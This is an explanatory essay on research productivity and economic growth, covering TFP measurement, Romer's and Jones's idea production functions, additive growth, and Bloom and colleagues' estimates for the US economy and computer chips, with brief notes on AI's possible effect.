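# Are ideas getting harder to find? Research productivity over the long run, in recessions and in AI

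## What research productivity and technological progress mean

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research yields. Economists care about it because technological progress raises productivity, letting people produce more from the same hours and machines. The US Congressional Research Service, in its briefing *Productivity Growth*, describes productivity growth as typically the most important determinant of long-run gains in income. Rich countries now have far more people working on research than they did in the mid-twentieth century, yet their economies do not grow faster. Some economists think this is because ideas have become harder to find, while others think ideas still arrive at the old rate but firms and markets turn fewer of them into growth. Separately, economists study how recessions affect research and whether an economy ever recovers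 the inventions that a slump delayed.

### Measuring technology

Economists cannot measure technology directly, so they infer it from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital. TFP growth is the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in those inputs. If a bakery doubles its staff and ovens and bakes twice as much bread, its TFP has not changed. If it bakes twice as much with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has doubled, whether or not better technology was the reason.

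The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official US series, does this calculation for the private economy outside farming. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), BLS reported that output rose 2.6% in 2025 and the combined input of labour and capital rose 1.7%, which left 0.8% for TFP after rounding. That 0.8% doesn't measure invention alone, because BLS warns that TFP also includes efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between producers. When a badly run shop closes and its customers go to a better one, for example, TFP rises though nobody has invented anything. Much of the disagreement over research productivity comes from this ambiguity.

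News reports more often quote labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. A warehouse that buys a second forklift raises its labour productivity, even if the forklift is an old model. Its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for. Labour productivity rose 2.2% in 2025, and BLS attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to more capital per hour, 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the workforce, mostly its age and education, and the rest to TFP.

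### Levels and growth rates

The level of technology is how productive the economy is at a given date. Its growth rate is the percentage change in that level over a year. People often confuse the two, which can change their conclusions.

If an economy's TFP index starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, it reaches 148.6 after twenty years. If one bad year leaves the index 3% below that path and growth then continues at 2%, it reaches only 144.1 by the same date. It will stay 3% below the original path unless the economy has a spell of faster growth. If growth instead slips from 2% to 1.5% and stays there, the index still rises every year, but after twenty years it is only 134.7. That is more than 9% below the original path, and the gap keeps widening.

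The same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a larger base, which matters when comparing growth rates over long periods. BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the annual TFP index that sets 2017 at 100, rose 28 points in the 25 years from 1948 to 1973, from 47.9 to 76.3. It rose 21 points from 2000 to 2025, from 87.2 to 108.4. The gain in points was about a quarter smaller in the later period, but the growth rate fell by more than half, from 1.9% to 0.9% a year. Economists nearly always use the growth rate because they assume that a good idea improves everything already in place by some percentage. This is a modelling choice, and the same data show a milder slowdown if ideas are assumed to add fixed amounts.

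### Research effort and patents

Under the definition BLS uses, research and development (R&D) is creative work that aims to add to the stock of knowledge in order to discover new products or improve existing ones. This includes the work of a drug company's laboratory but not most of the everyday tinkering that makes shops and offices better at what they do, although such tinkering may well raise TFP.

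Economists usually measure the amount of research by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. They call the result the number of effective researchers. A firm that spends $10 million on research when a skilled worker earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers. If its budget and the wage both double, it still has 100. Spending alone is a less useful measure because it rises with salaries even when nobody does more research. A headcount would give a new graduate and a leading chemist equal weight and leave out the equipment they use. Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers.

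Ideas are even harder to count, and the most common stand-in is the patent. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using an invention, in return for publishing how it works. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that patents are an attractive measure because an invention has to be new enough to qualify and valuable enough for somebody to bother applying. But patent counts miss the many inventions that firms keep secret, and a simple count treats a patent on a jet engine the same as one on the shape of a bottle cap.

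### Three claims that sound alike

People use the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" for at least three claims: that each researcher produces fewer ideas, that each researcher produces less growth, and that growth itself is slowing. One of these can be true of an economy without the others being true. The example below, which uses made-up numbers, starts with 100 researchers who produce 50 ideas a year and 2% growth, and then shows three ways the economy could change.

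| Case | Researchers | Ideas a year | Growth a year | Ideas per researcher | Growth per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 2% | 0.5 | 2 points |
| Ideas get harder to find | 200 | 50 | 2% | 0.25 | 1 point |
| Ideas go unused | 200 | 100 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 point |
| Research shrinks | 50 | 25 | 1% | 0.5 | 2 points |

If ideas get harder to find, an economy might need twice as many researchers to keep growing at 2%. Each researcher would then yield half as much growth, but the growth rate alone wouldn't show this decline. Computer chips are a well-known real example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

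Growth per researcher can also halve because ideas go unused, even if every researcher is as inventive as before. Asterisk gives a hypothetical example in which breeders keep producing better seed varieties, but farmers never plant them because the farmers have not heard of them or because switching is risky. Crop yields would then stagnate, and someone who looked only at yields and research budgets would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

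In the last row growth has halved while research is as productive as ever. The economy simply does less of it.

So we can't infer research productivity from a growth rate alone. If we also count researchers, we can show that each one produces less growth than before. Showing that each one has fewer ideas requires a separate measure of ideas, which is why so much of the debate is about patents, despite their faults.

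### The American record since 1948

The United States has the longest run of good data, and for most of its modern history its growth rate changed little. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* estimates that income per person (GDP per person, adjusted for inflation) grew 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007, a period that includes the Great Depression and both world wars. The table divides the postwar years into shorter periods. The TFP growth rates come from the BLS index. For income per person, the first row uses Jones's figure and the others use the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*.

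| Period | TFP growth, % a year | Growth of income per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 1.9 | 2.5 (from 1950) |
| 1973–95 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2005–19 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2019–25 | 1.0 | 1.8 (to 2024) |

TFP growth collapsed after 1973, came back for about a decade with computers and the internet, and then faded again. Income per person held up much better than TFP between 1973 and 1995, because a larger share of the population took jobs and each worker had more capital to work with. After 2005 income slowed as well. Motahar (2025), in *U.S. Economic Growth*, calculates 1.21% a year for 2007 to 2025, against 1.96% for the whole period since 1947. (Motahar's figure for 2021 to 2025 alone is a handsome 2.48%, but that stretch begins with the rebound from the pandemic.)

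Start and end dates matter this much because of recessions. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025), a presentation from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, defines a recession as beginning just after a peak in economic activity and running to the next trough, or low point. Measured TFP is procyclical, meaning that it rises in booms and falls in recessions. It fell 3.4% in 1974 and almost 6% between 1979 and 1982. In a slump, firms keep staff and machines that they do not fully use, so output drops faster than measured inputs, and measured TFP falls even if technology has not got worse. Some TFP series correct for this, but the BLS series does not, so a single year of it is weak evidence about technology.

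The newest US growth figures are decent but unremarkable. BLS puts TFP growth at 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Income per person was 1.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real gross domestic product per capita*. Labour productivity rose 2.1% over the same twelve months, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which equals the average since 1947 in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

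These numbers do not yet clearly show an effect from AI. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that business output per hour has grown 2.5% a year since the start of 2023. About half of that came from new capital and from using existing capacity more intensively. TFP, which excludes both, grew 0.7% a year, a little above the 0.5% of 2005 to 2022 and far below the 2% of 1996 to 2004. Among the industries that use AI most, professional services now add more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education do not.

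It may be too early to tell whether productivity growth has sped up. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts history into periods of fast and slow growth. For the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the economy was in a fast period based on labour productivity, and 21% based on TFP. Its results were also inconclusive when it was run on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, and labour productivity again gave the more hopeful reading. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) starts its long-run TFP forecast from a weighted average of the past 25 years, as Betz explains, and adjusts it for new developments. In February 2026 it projected faster productivity growth as more businesses adopt generative AI.

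### Gordon, Cowen and the idea of stagnation

Two American economists brought the slowdown to wide public attention before most studies of research productivity appeared. Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had lived for centuries on "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, a backlog of major scientific breakthroughs, and bright children who had not yet been schooled, and that it had used up most of this by the 1970s. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) made the historical case at length. It argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once, and that computers have done much less. Gordon's forecasts of slow growth also rest on ageing, debt, inequality and stalled schooling, which are separate from how hard it is to invent things.

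In a 2012 paper, Gordon wrote that growth in income per person had fallen in three steps, in 1964, 1972 and 1987. The Breakthrough Institute's *Is Economic Growth Coming to an End?* disputes this as inconsistent with the data. The objection looks right about 1964, since Motahar's table has growth rising from 1.8% a year in the 1950s to almost 3% in the 1960s. Growth did drop after 1972, from 2.8% a year between 1964 and 1972 to 2.1% between 1972 and 1987, according to the World Bank series. The change at 1987 is barely visible, with growth of 2.0% a year over the next twenty years. Growth did slow, but less neatly than Gordon's three steps suggest. Both books are mainly about slowing growth. They explain it by a shortage of great inventions, but that explanation needs separate evidence.

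### Decades and business cycles

Over decades, the question about research productivity is whether steady growth requires a constant research effort or an ever-larger one. Over a business cycle, which lasts from a few years to a decade or so, the question is whether a recession reduces research and invention, and whether the economy catches up afterwards or stays on a lower path.

Both matter to people who forecast AI. AI has improved while the number of researchers and the computing power used to develop it have grown very fast, and neither can grow at that pace forever. If each further advance takes more research than the one before, progress will slow once that growth slows, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to make up the difference. The business cycle matters because AI companies pay for their research partly with outside investment, which a recession or a change in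 investor sentiment could cut within months. Forecasters have to judge whether such a cut would delay a given capability by a year or so, or slow progress for much longer.

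## How economic models link research effort to growth

Economists use an equation called the idea production function to calculate the growth rate of technology from the amount of research. They disagree mainly about whether a higher level of technology makes the next improvement harder to find. If it does, a constant research effort cannot keep an economy growing at a constant rate.

### Romer's equation

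In 1990 Paul Romer published a growth model that later won him a Nobel Prize, and in 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published another that leads to the same equation. If A is the level of technology and S is the number of effective researchers, then

growth of A = α × S

Here α is research productivity, which is constant. If 100 researchers produce 2% growth a year, 200 produce 4%, and a team that stays at 100 keeps the economy growing at 2% forever. Economists call this fully endogenous growth. Under this model, a government could permanently raise the growth rate with a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers.

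In Romer's model, A is the number of different products, and researchers invent new ones. In Aghion and Howitt's model, inventions improve the quality of products, and each one raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, and in both models the equation makes the strong assumption that this help grows exactly in step with technology. Once technology has doubled, a 2% gain is twice as big in absolute terms, so the same researchers must achieve twice as much each year to sustain 2% growth.

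Romer's more lasting contribution, which his critics mostly accept, was to work out what follows from ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with office software. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, which is why more researchers can make everybody richer.

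### Jones's objection

In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the equation did not fit US data. The number of US scientists and engineers doing R&D rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If α were constant, growth should have risen roughly fivefold, from 2% to about 10%, but it did not rise at all.

Romer later accepted this view. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, he said that Jones was right and that the model needs some kind of diminishing returns.

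Jones's solution was to let research productivity fall as technology advances. In its general form the equation becomes

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, the last term disappears and the model returns to Romer's assumption. If β is 1, doubling technology halves the growth that a given research effort produces. If β is 3.4, doubling technology cuts that growth by more than 90%.

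The exponent λ accounts for a separate problem, that people doing research at the same time can duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race to the same discovery. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 68%. Economists have not agreed on a value, and Michael Kremer has considered one above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from a larger network. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main case. They argue that dividing research spending by wages already allows for less talented recruits, who earn less. They also expect λ to be lower in the short run, because a field that doubles its research within a year will probably duplicate more work than one that doubles it over two decades.

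### Why ideas might get harder to find

Jones's 1995 equation gives no reason why β should be above zero, but Samuel Kortum offered one in 1997. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random and keep only those that beat the best one so far. The next draw has about a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record after 100 draws, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance after 1,000. The chance falls because the record gets harder to beat, even though researchers are no less clever than before.

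The size of each improvement depends on how common extremely good ideas are. Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which huge outliers are rare but not vanishingly so, as with city sizes. In the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023) derives that the quality of the best idea then rises in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power 1/β, where a higher β means that outstanding ideas are scarcer. If β is 3, doubling the quality of the best idea takes eight times as many draws.

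Paul Segerstrom reached a similar result in 1998 by changing Aghion and Howitt's ladder so that each rung takes more research to climb than the one below. Economists call all these models semi-endogenous. In them, research still drives growth, but a constant amount of research cannot sustain a constant growth rate.

### How much growth a given research effort supports

To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that technology is growing steadily. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On the right, S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of research, while A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of technology. The two can offset each other only if

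growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

Suppose β is 3.4, the estimate for the whole US economy in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues, and λ is 1. Research effort that grows 4.3% a year supports TFP growth of 4.3 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.3% a year. If research effort grows 2% a year, TFP growth settles at about 0.6%. If research effort stops growing, TFP growth fades towards zero.

In the first case, research productivity falls by 4.3% a year indefinitely, but TFP growth never slows. So falling research productivity does not by itself mean stagnation, which is a risk only when the growth of research slows. When research expands faster, its productivity also falls faster, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues think this happened with computer chips, where strong demand kept drawing in more research.

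Even then it would not arrive at once. The next table applies the equation to 50 years of fixed research effort, starting from a technology index of 100 and continuously compounded growth of 2% a year.

| β | Index after 50 years | Growth rate by then | Index points gained per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 2.0% | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 249 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 3.4 | 155 | 0.5% | 0.7 |

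When β is exactly 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same number of points every year. When β is below 1, they add more points each year, but too few to keep the percentage growth rate constant. When β is above 1, they add fewer points each year. Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy.

The models also predict different effects from a one-off increase in research. Under Romer's equation, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Under Jones's, with a β of 3.4 and a λ of 1, growth doubles at first and then drifts back to its old rate, leaving technology about 23% higher than it would have been. The drift is slower when β is smaller. In Jones's example of an economy that starts with 2% growth and has a long-run rate of 1%, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if β is 3. If β is 0.2, it takes 203 years, which is permanent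 for most practical purposes.

### Population and the very long run

The share of people who work in research can rise for a long time, but it cannot pass 100%, so in the long run research can grow only as fast as the population unless machines take over some of the work. Jones uses this reasoning to split US growth per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year on average, into its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
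|---|---|
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely. Better allocation includes the decline of discrimination that had kept women and Black Americans out of jobs they were good at, and that gain ends once the barriers are gone. Jones's model therefore implies that growth will eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. The figures are rough, as Jones says, and the split between population and research share depends on an assumed value for how strongly research raises income. But the exact numbers don't affect the general argument that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for decades because of increases that cannot continue forever.

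Research effort could still grow. Many talented people in China and India have never had the chance to do research, and Jones cites an estimate that only 12% of inventors were women in 2016. On the same assumptions, tripling the world's research effort would eventually raise incomes by about 40%.

A shrinking population would be much worse for growth than a stable one. If research effort falls by a constant percentage each year, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology initially grows 1% a year while research effort shrinks 1% a year. By Jones's formula, with a β of 3, technology never gets more than 59% above its starting level. Even under Romer's assumption that β is 0, the ceiling is only 172% above the starting level.

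### The problem of units

The value of β depends on how one measures technology. Chip density has grown about 35% a year while the productivity of chip research has fallen about 7% a year, and Bloom and colleagues divide the second figure by the first to get a β of 0.2. Suppose an engineer instead measured chips by the square root of the transistor count, which is the number along one edge of a square chip with its transistors in a grid. Measured growth would halve to 17.5% a year. Research productivity would still fall 7% a year, because the growth rate is constant on either measure while research effort rises. So β would double to 0.4 for the same chips and the same research.

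This makes it risky to compare β across fields. Bloom and colleagues conclude from the figures of 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy that diminishing returns are much weaker in chips. That may be true, but part of the gap arises because chip progress is measured by counting transistors. Doubling TFP doubles what an economy can produce from the same inputs, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double its usefulness.

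Jones's full model avoids this problem by including another exponent, σ, for how strongly output responds to technology. Long-run growth in income per person is then λσ/β times the growth rate of research. Measuring technology by its square root doubles both σ and β, so predicted growth stays the same. β alone is therefore not enough to predict how much growth a field will deliver.

A deeper problem is that the result depends on assuming each idea adds a fixed percentage, as Guzey and colleagues show for chips. For the same chips and researchers, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

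Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose percentages for convenience, and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For medicine, though, they count the years of life that better treatment adds, because life expectancy has tended to rise by constant amounts. Guzey and colleagues object that if economists pick whichever unit makes past progress look steady, the measured flow of ideas will always be flat, and research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

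In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print with their essay, the Bloom team argue that ideas have no natural unit and that they care about exponential growth because it is behind the long rise in living standards. They add that if a field needs ever more researchers just to improve by constant amounts, exponential growth there must be getting even harder. This is a good defence of the claim that steady percentage growth takes more and more research, but a weaker defence of the everyday reading of their title, that a researcher today has fewer or worse ideas than one in 1970.

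### More products instead of harder ideas

In the late 1990s several economists tried to reconcile Romer's constant research productivity with Jones's facts. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, as well as Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, argued that a larger economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them. If N is the number of products, then for each product

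growth of quality = α × S ÷ N

Suppose an economy has 100 researchers and 10 products, and the quality of each product improves 2% a year. Later it has 1,000 researchers and 100 products. Each product still has 10 researchers and still improves 2% a year. The number of researchers has risen tenfold and growth has not changed, but ideas have not become harder to find. A subsidy that puts more researchers on each product would still raise growth permanently.

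Long-run trends offer one way to choose between this account and Jones's. In the product-variety model, where the number of products rises with the population, growth depends on the share of people who do research, while in Jones's equation it depends on how fast research effort grows. So if research stays a constant share of the economy but grows more slowly than before, Jones's equation implies that TFP growth will fall, and the product-variety model implies that it won't. In 2007 Joonkyung Ha and Howitt used trends in R&D and productivity to argue against the semi-endogenous models.

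The years since then fit Jones's model a little better. US research employment grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, according to Jones's slides, and US TFP growth slowed in the same period. But this is weak evidence, because ideas cross borders and worldwide research employment growth hardly slowed, from 3.2% a year in 1991–2003 to 3.0% in 2003–18.

A more direct test is to look at one product at a time. If researchers have simply spread across more products, the number working on each should be roughly constant. Jones says he and his co-authors wrote the Bloom paper largely to test this. Chips are a clear counterexample, because the 18-fold rise in research was all within one line of products.

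Guzey and colleagues doubt that case studies of this kind can settle whether ideas are getting harder to find. They point out that economists a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or electrical relays, and would have learned nothing about the transistor, which came later. Progress may slow in every existing field while new fields keep opening up.

Bloom and colleagues reply with the extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. This is Romer's original model, with A as the number of products, and Jones's objection to it still applies because total research has soared while growth has not.

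Research productivity could still be constant in the search for new products, even if it is falling within each existing one, provided that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products. Bloom and colleagues admit that this is possible but think it unlikely, because it is hard to see why the number of people looking for new products would stay fixed as the population grows.

### Growth by constant amounts

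All the models so far treat steady percentage growth as normal. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Bloom paper, DeLong (2017) asked why that should be the benchmark. DeLong was also not surprised that an innovation now does less for human well-being, since people are so much richer than they were.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) describes US TFP as rising by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of almost 2.5% at first, about 1.2% after 40 years, when TFP had roughly doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this view there was no slowdown after the 1970s, and economists saw one only because they expected the annual increases to get bigger.

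To test whether TFP growth is additive or exponential, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to data from 1947–83 and used each to forecast TFP from 1984 to 2019. The straight line was much more accurate. In rolling 10- and 20-year forecasts for the United States from 1890 onwards, the exponential model's errors were at least 25% larger than the linear model's. Living standards would still rise under additive growth, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital per worker. Income per person would rise by growing amounts, although its percentage growth rate would tend towards zero.

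In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) make the fullest case so far for the additive model. They re-estimate each model's trend as new data arrive and score the forecasts it would have made ten years ahead. Data up to 1960 are not enough to tell the models apart. By 2022 the probability of the additive model is close to 1, even for someone who started out strongly favouring the exponential one. Professional forecasters' predictions also look more like the additive model's, whether or not the forecasters have that model in mind.

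The evidence for the additive model is strong for the decades since the Second World War, but the model is less convincing as a general law because the size of the yearly productivity gain has changed. Philippon finds that it rose around 1930, and British data suggest earlier breaks in the late 1600s and early 1800s. The model does not predict these breaks, which account for most of the acceleration in growth over several centuries. A forecast that runs past the next break would be far too low.

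The statistical comparison tests the two models' assumptions about random shocks to TFP as well as their trends. The additive model assumes that the shocks keep the same absolute size, while the exponential model assumes that they grow with TFP. Philippon finds that their absolute size has hardly changed since 1890, so the additive model may score higher partly because it describes the shocks better. That can't be the whole explanation, because its central forecasts were also more accurate.

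Whether growth is additive also depends on how technology is measured. Many models, including Charles Jones's, measure how much technology multiplies the work of labour alone, whereas Philippon measures how much it multiplies labour and capital together. If capital's share of income is 30%, converting Philippon's measure into the other means raising it to the power of about 1.4, which turns a straight line into a curve that bends upwards. Exponential growth stays exponential under any such conversion, which is one reason to keep it as the benchmark.

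Additive growth does not show that research is as productive as ever. Jones and colleagues infer that β is close to 1, but under the idea production function this follows only if total research effort has been roughly constant. They note that formal R&D covers only a fraction of innovative activity, so the official figures may overstate how much total effort has grown. If effort has grown by about 4% a year while the yearly gain stayed the same, each researcher's absolute contribution has shrunk by about 4% a year, and β must be well above 1.

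Kortum's search model assumes that the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution. Charles Jones's slides show that if it follows an exponential distribution instead, which makes outstanding ideas scarcer, exponentially growing research improves the best idea by a constant amount each year.

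## The measured fall in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of research productivity, in a paper that circulated in draft from 2016 and was published in 2020. They compared research effort with progress across the US economy, in chips, crops and medicine, and at thousands of listed companies. In nearly every case, effort rose a great deal while progress continued at about the same rate or slowed, so research productivity fell.

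The table gives their main estimates. Where a crop has two figures, the first covers only research on breeding and genetic engineering, and the second adds research on protecting crops. For heart disease, research effort is measured by scientific publications in the first figure and by clinical trials in the second. The medical cases have no β because progress there is measured as a number of drugs or years of life rather than a growth rate.

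| Case | Period | Research productivity, % a year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1 | 14 | 3.1 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 / −6.2 | 7 / 11 | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 / −4.4 | 9 / 16 | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 / +1.3 | 21 / rising | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 / −3.3 | 11 / 21 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
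| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | 20 | – |
| All cancers (publications) | 1975–2006 | −0.6 | 116 | – |
| Breast cancer (trials) | 1975–2006 | −10.1 | 7 | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7 / −7.2 | 19 / 10 | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5 | 15 | 1.1 |

The β of 3.1 for the US economy replaces the 2017 working paper's estimate of 3.4. The often-quoted halving time of 13 years corresponds to the working paper's slightly faster decline of 5.3% a year.

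### Why divide spending by wages?

To count effective researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college.

Dividing research spending by wages, rather than by consumer prices, tests whether a fixed number of people can keep technology growing at a constant rate. Suppose the population is fixed, the economy always spends 3% of its output on research, and both technology and wages grow 2% a year after inflation. After 35 years, wages and research spending have both doubled. If spending is adjusted only for consumer prices, research productivity appears to have halved, even though the same share of the same population is still producing the same growth. Dividing by wages shows no change, so it is a fair test of Romer's assumption that research productivity is constant.

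Measuring research effort by wages also adjusts for talent, provided that weaker researchers earn proportionately less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks talent this closely. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. If an industry loses ten geniuses and hires a thousand ordinary researchers at a fifth of their pay, its wage bill rises 20-fold. Bloom and colleagues would record that as 20 times the research effort, even if the newcomers achieved no more than the ten who left.

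This objection is stronger for a single industry than for the whole economy, because the economy keeps the talent of gifted engineers who leave chips for software. But a milder form still applies to the whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites Ekerdt and Wu's argument that new researchers may be less productive than the average researcher, and that dividing by wages may not fully correct for this.

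The expansion of college education causes a similar problem. If graduates are now a less select group, pay for a given level of ability has risen faster than the average graduate's pay, so the wage method overstates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of graduate pay and got similar results.

### The whole US economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and 2000–2014, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Over the same period, TFP growth slowed from 1.82% to 1.01% a year, according to the data files that Guzey and colleagues examined. Growth per unit of effort therefore fell about 41-fold (23 × 1.8).

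Most of that fall reflects the rise in research effort. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. If TFP growth had stayed at 1.82%, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP would now be growing about 42% a year.

Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but it rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s, when computers and the internet raised growth.

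Guzey and colleagues object most strongly to the use of TFP. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. By the Bloom team's method, research productivity was negative over that period, which would imply that the country was losing knowledge of how to make things. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

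These examples are good reasons not to treat TFP as a record of invention in any one decade or country, but they are a weaker objection to a comparison across seventy years. Bloom and colleagues accept that TFP also reflects how well an economy allocates its resources, though they think no reasonable correction would reverse the result.

The size of the fall supports them, as another of Guzey's examples shows. Official statistics largely miss the value of free online services, and Guzey and colleagues suggest that someone who earns $200,000 might value the internet at $100,000 a year or more. If everybody had gained unmeasured value equal to half their income over thirty years, true growth would have been about 1.4 percentage points a year higher than measured. Research productivity would then have fallen about 18-fold instead of 41-fold. The result also doesn't depend on measuring progress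 in percentages. TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so if ideas add fixed amounts to it, each unit of effort still yields only about one-fourteenth as much as it did then.

The figures for effort may be a bigger weakness. In the 1930s many inventions came from engineers and mechanics whose work never appeared in a research budget. If the national accounts missed half of the research done then but miss none today, the true fall would be about 20-fold. More generally, Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of research in a young field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

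### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows continuously at 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then dividing by wages. This gives the 18-fold rise in effort mentioned earlier. Because the growth rate is constant, research productivity falls by the same factor.

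Chip companies also do research unrelated to packing in more transistors. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel that share dropped from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. With these weights, research productivity fell only 8-fold. It fell 11-fold when they also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer companies that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars. With the same halving and a broader count of industry research, it fell 26-fold.

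Measured with Intel's research alone, research productivity fell by a factor of 347, and the blog Nintil asks whether Intel became worse at research. The figure is weak evidence of that, because it compares the large company Intel became with the young company it was in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. But the industry totals can't rule out that large chip companies became less efficient, since poorly run laboratories and harder problems both raise the cost of each doubling.

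#### Why the fall is fast but β is low

Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is only 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.1 for the economy, because β measures the fall relative to technological progress rather than time. Chip density grew 35% a year, rising about three-million-fold over the period, while research productivity fell 18-fold. US TFP only tripled or so, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Each doubling of chip density therefore made research about 13% less productive, while each doubling of TFP made it almost 90% less productive. Chip density doubled so often that research productivity still fell faster per year in chips.

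The fast growth of chip research caused this decline, and part of the gap between 0.2 and 3.1 comes from measuring chips by transistor count.

#### How robust is the 18-fold figure?

Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could remove the decline. They start from the 8-fold estimate and suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research went into products such as sensors and solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise in relevant effort. They then suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% and became a quarter as productive, which cancels the rest of the rise. If older companies are also twice as bureaucratic, ideas have become easier to find.

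There is evidence for some of this. In the Bloom team's data for 2014, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia together count as about 102,000 effective researchers. These companies design chips but pay others to manufacture them, so it is unclear how much they did to increase transistor density. The assumption about talent is much more speculative, because it applies results from long-term studies of mathematically gifted children to a shift in ability that nobody has measured.

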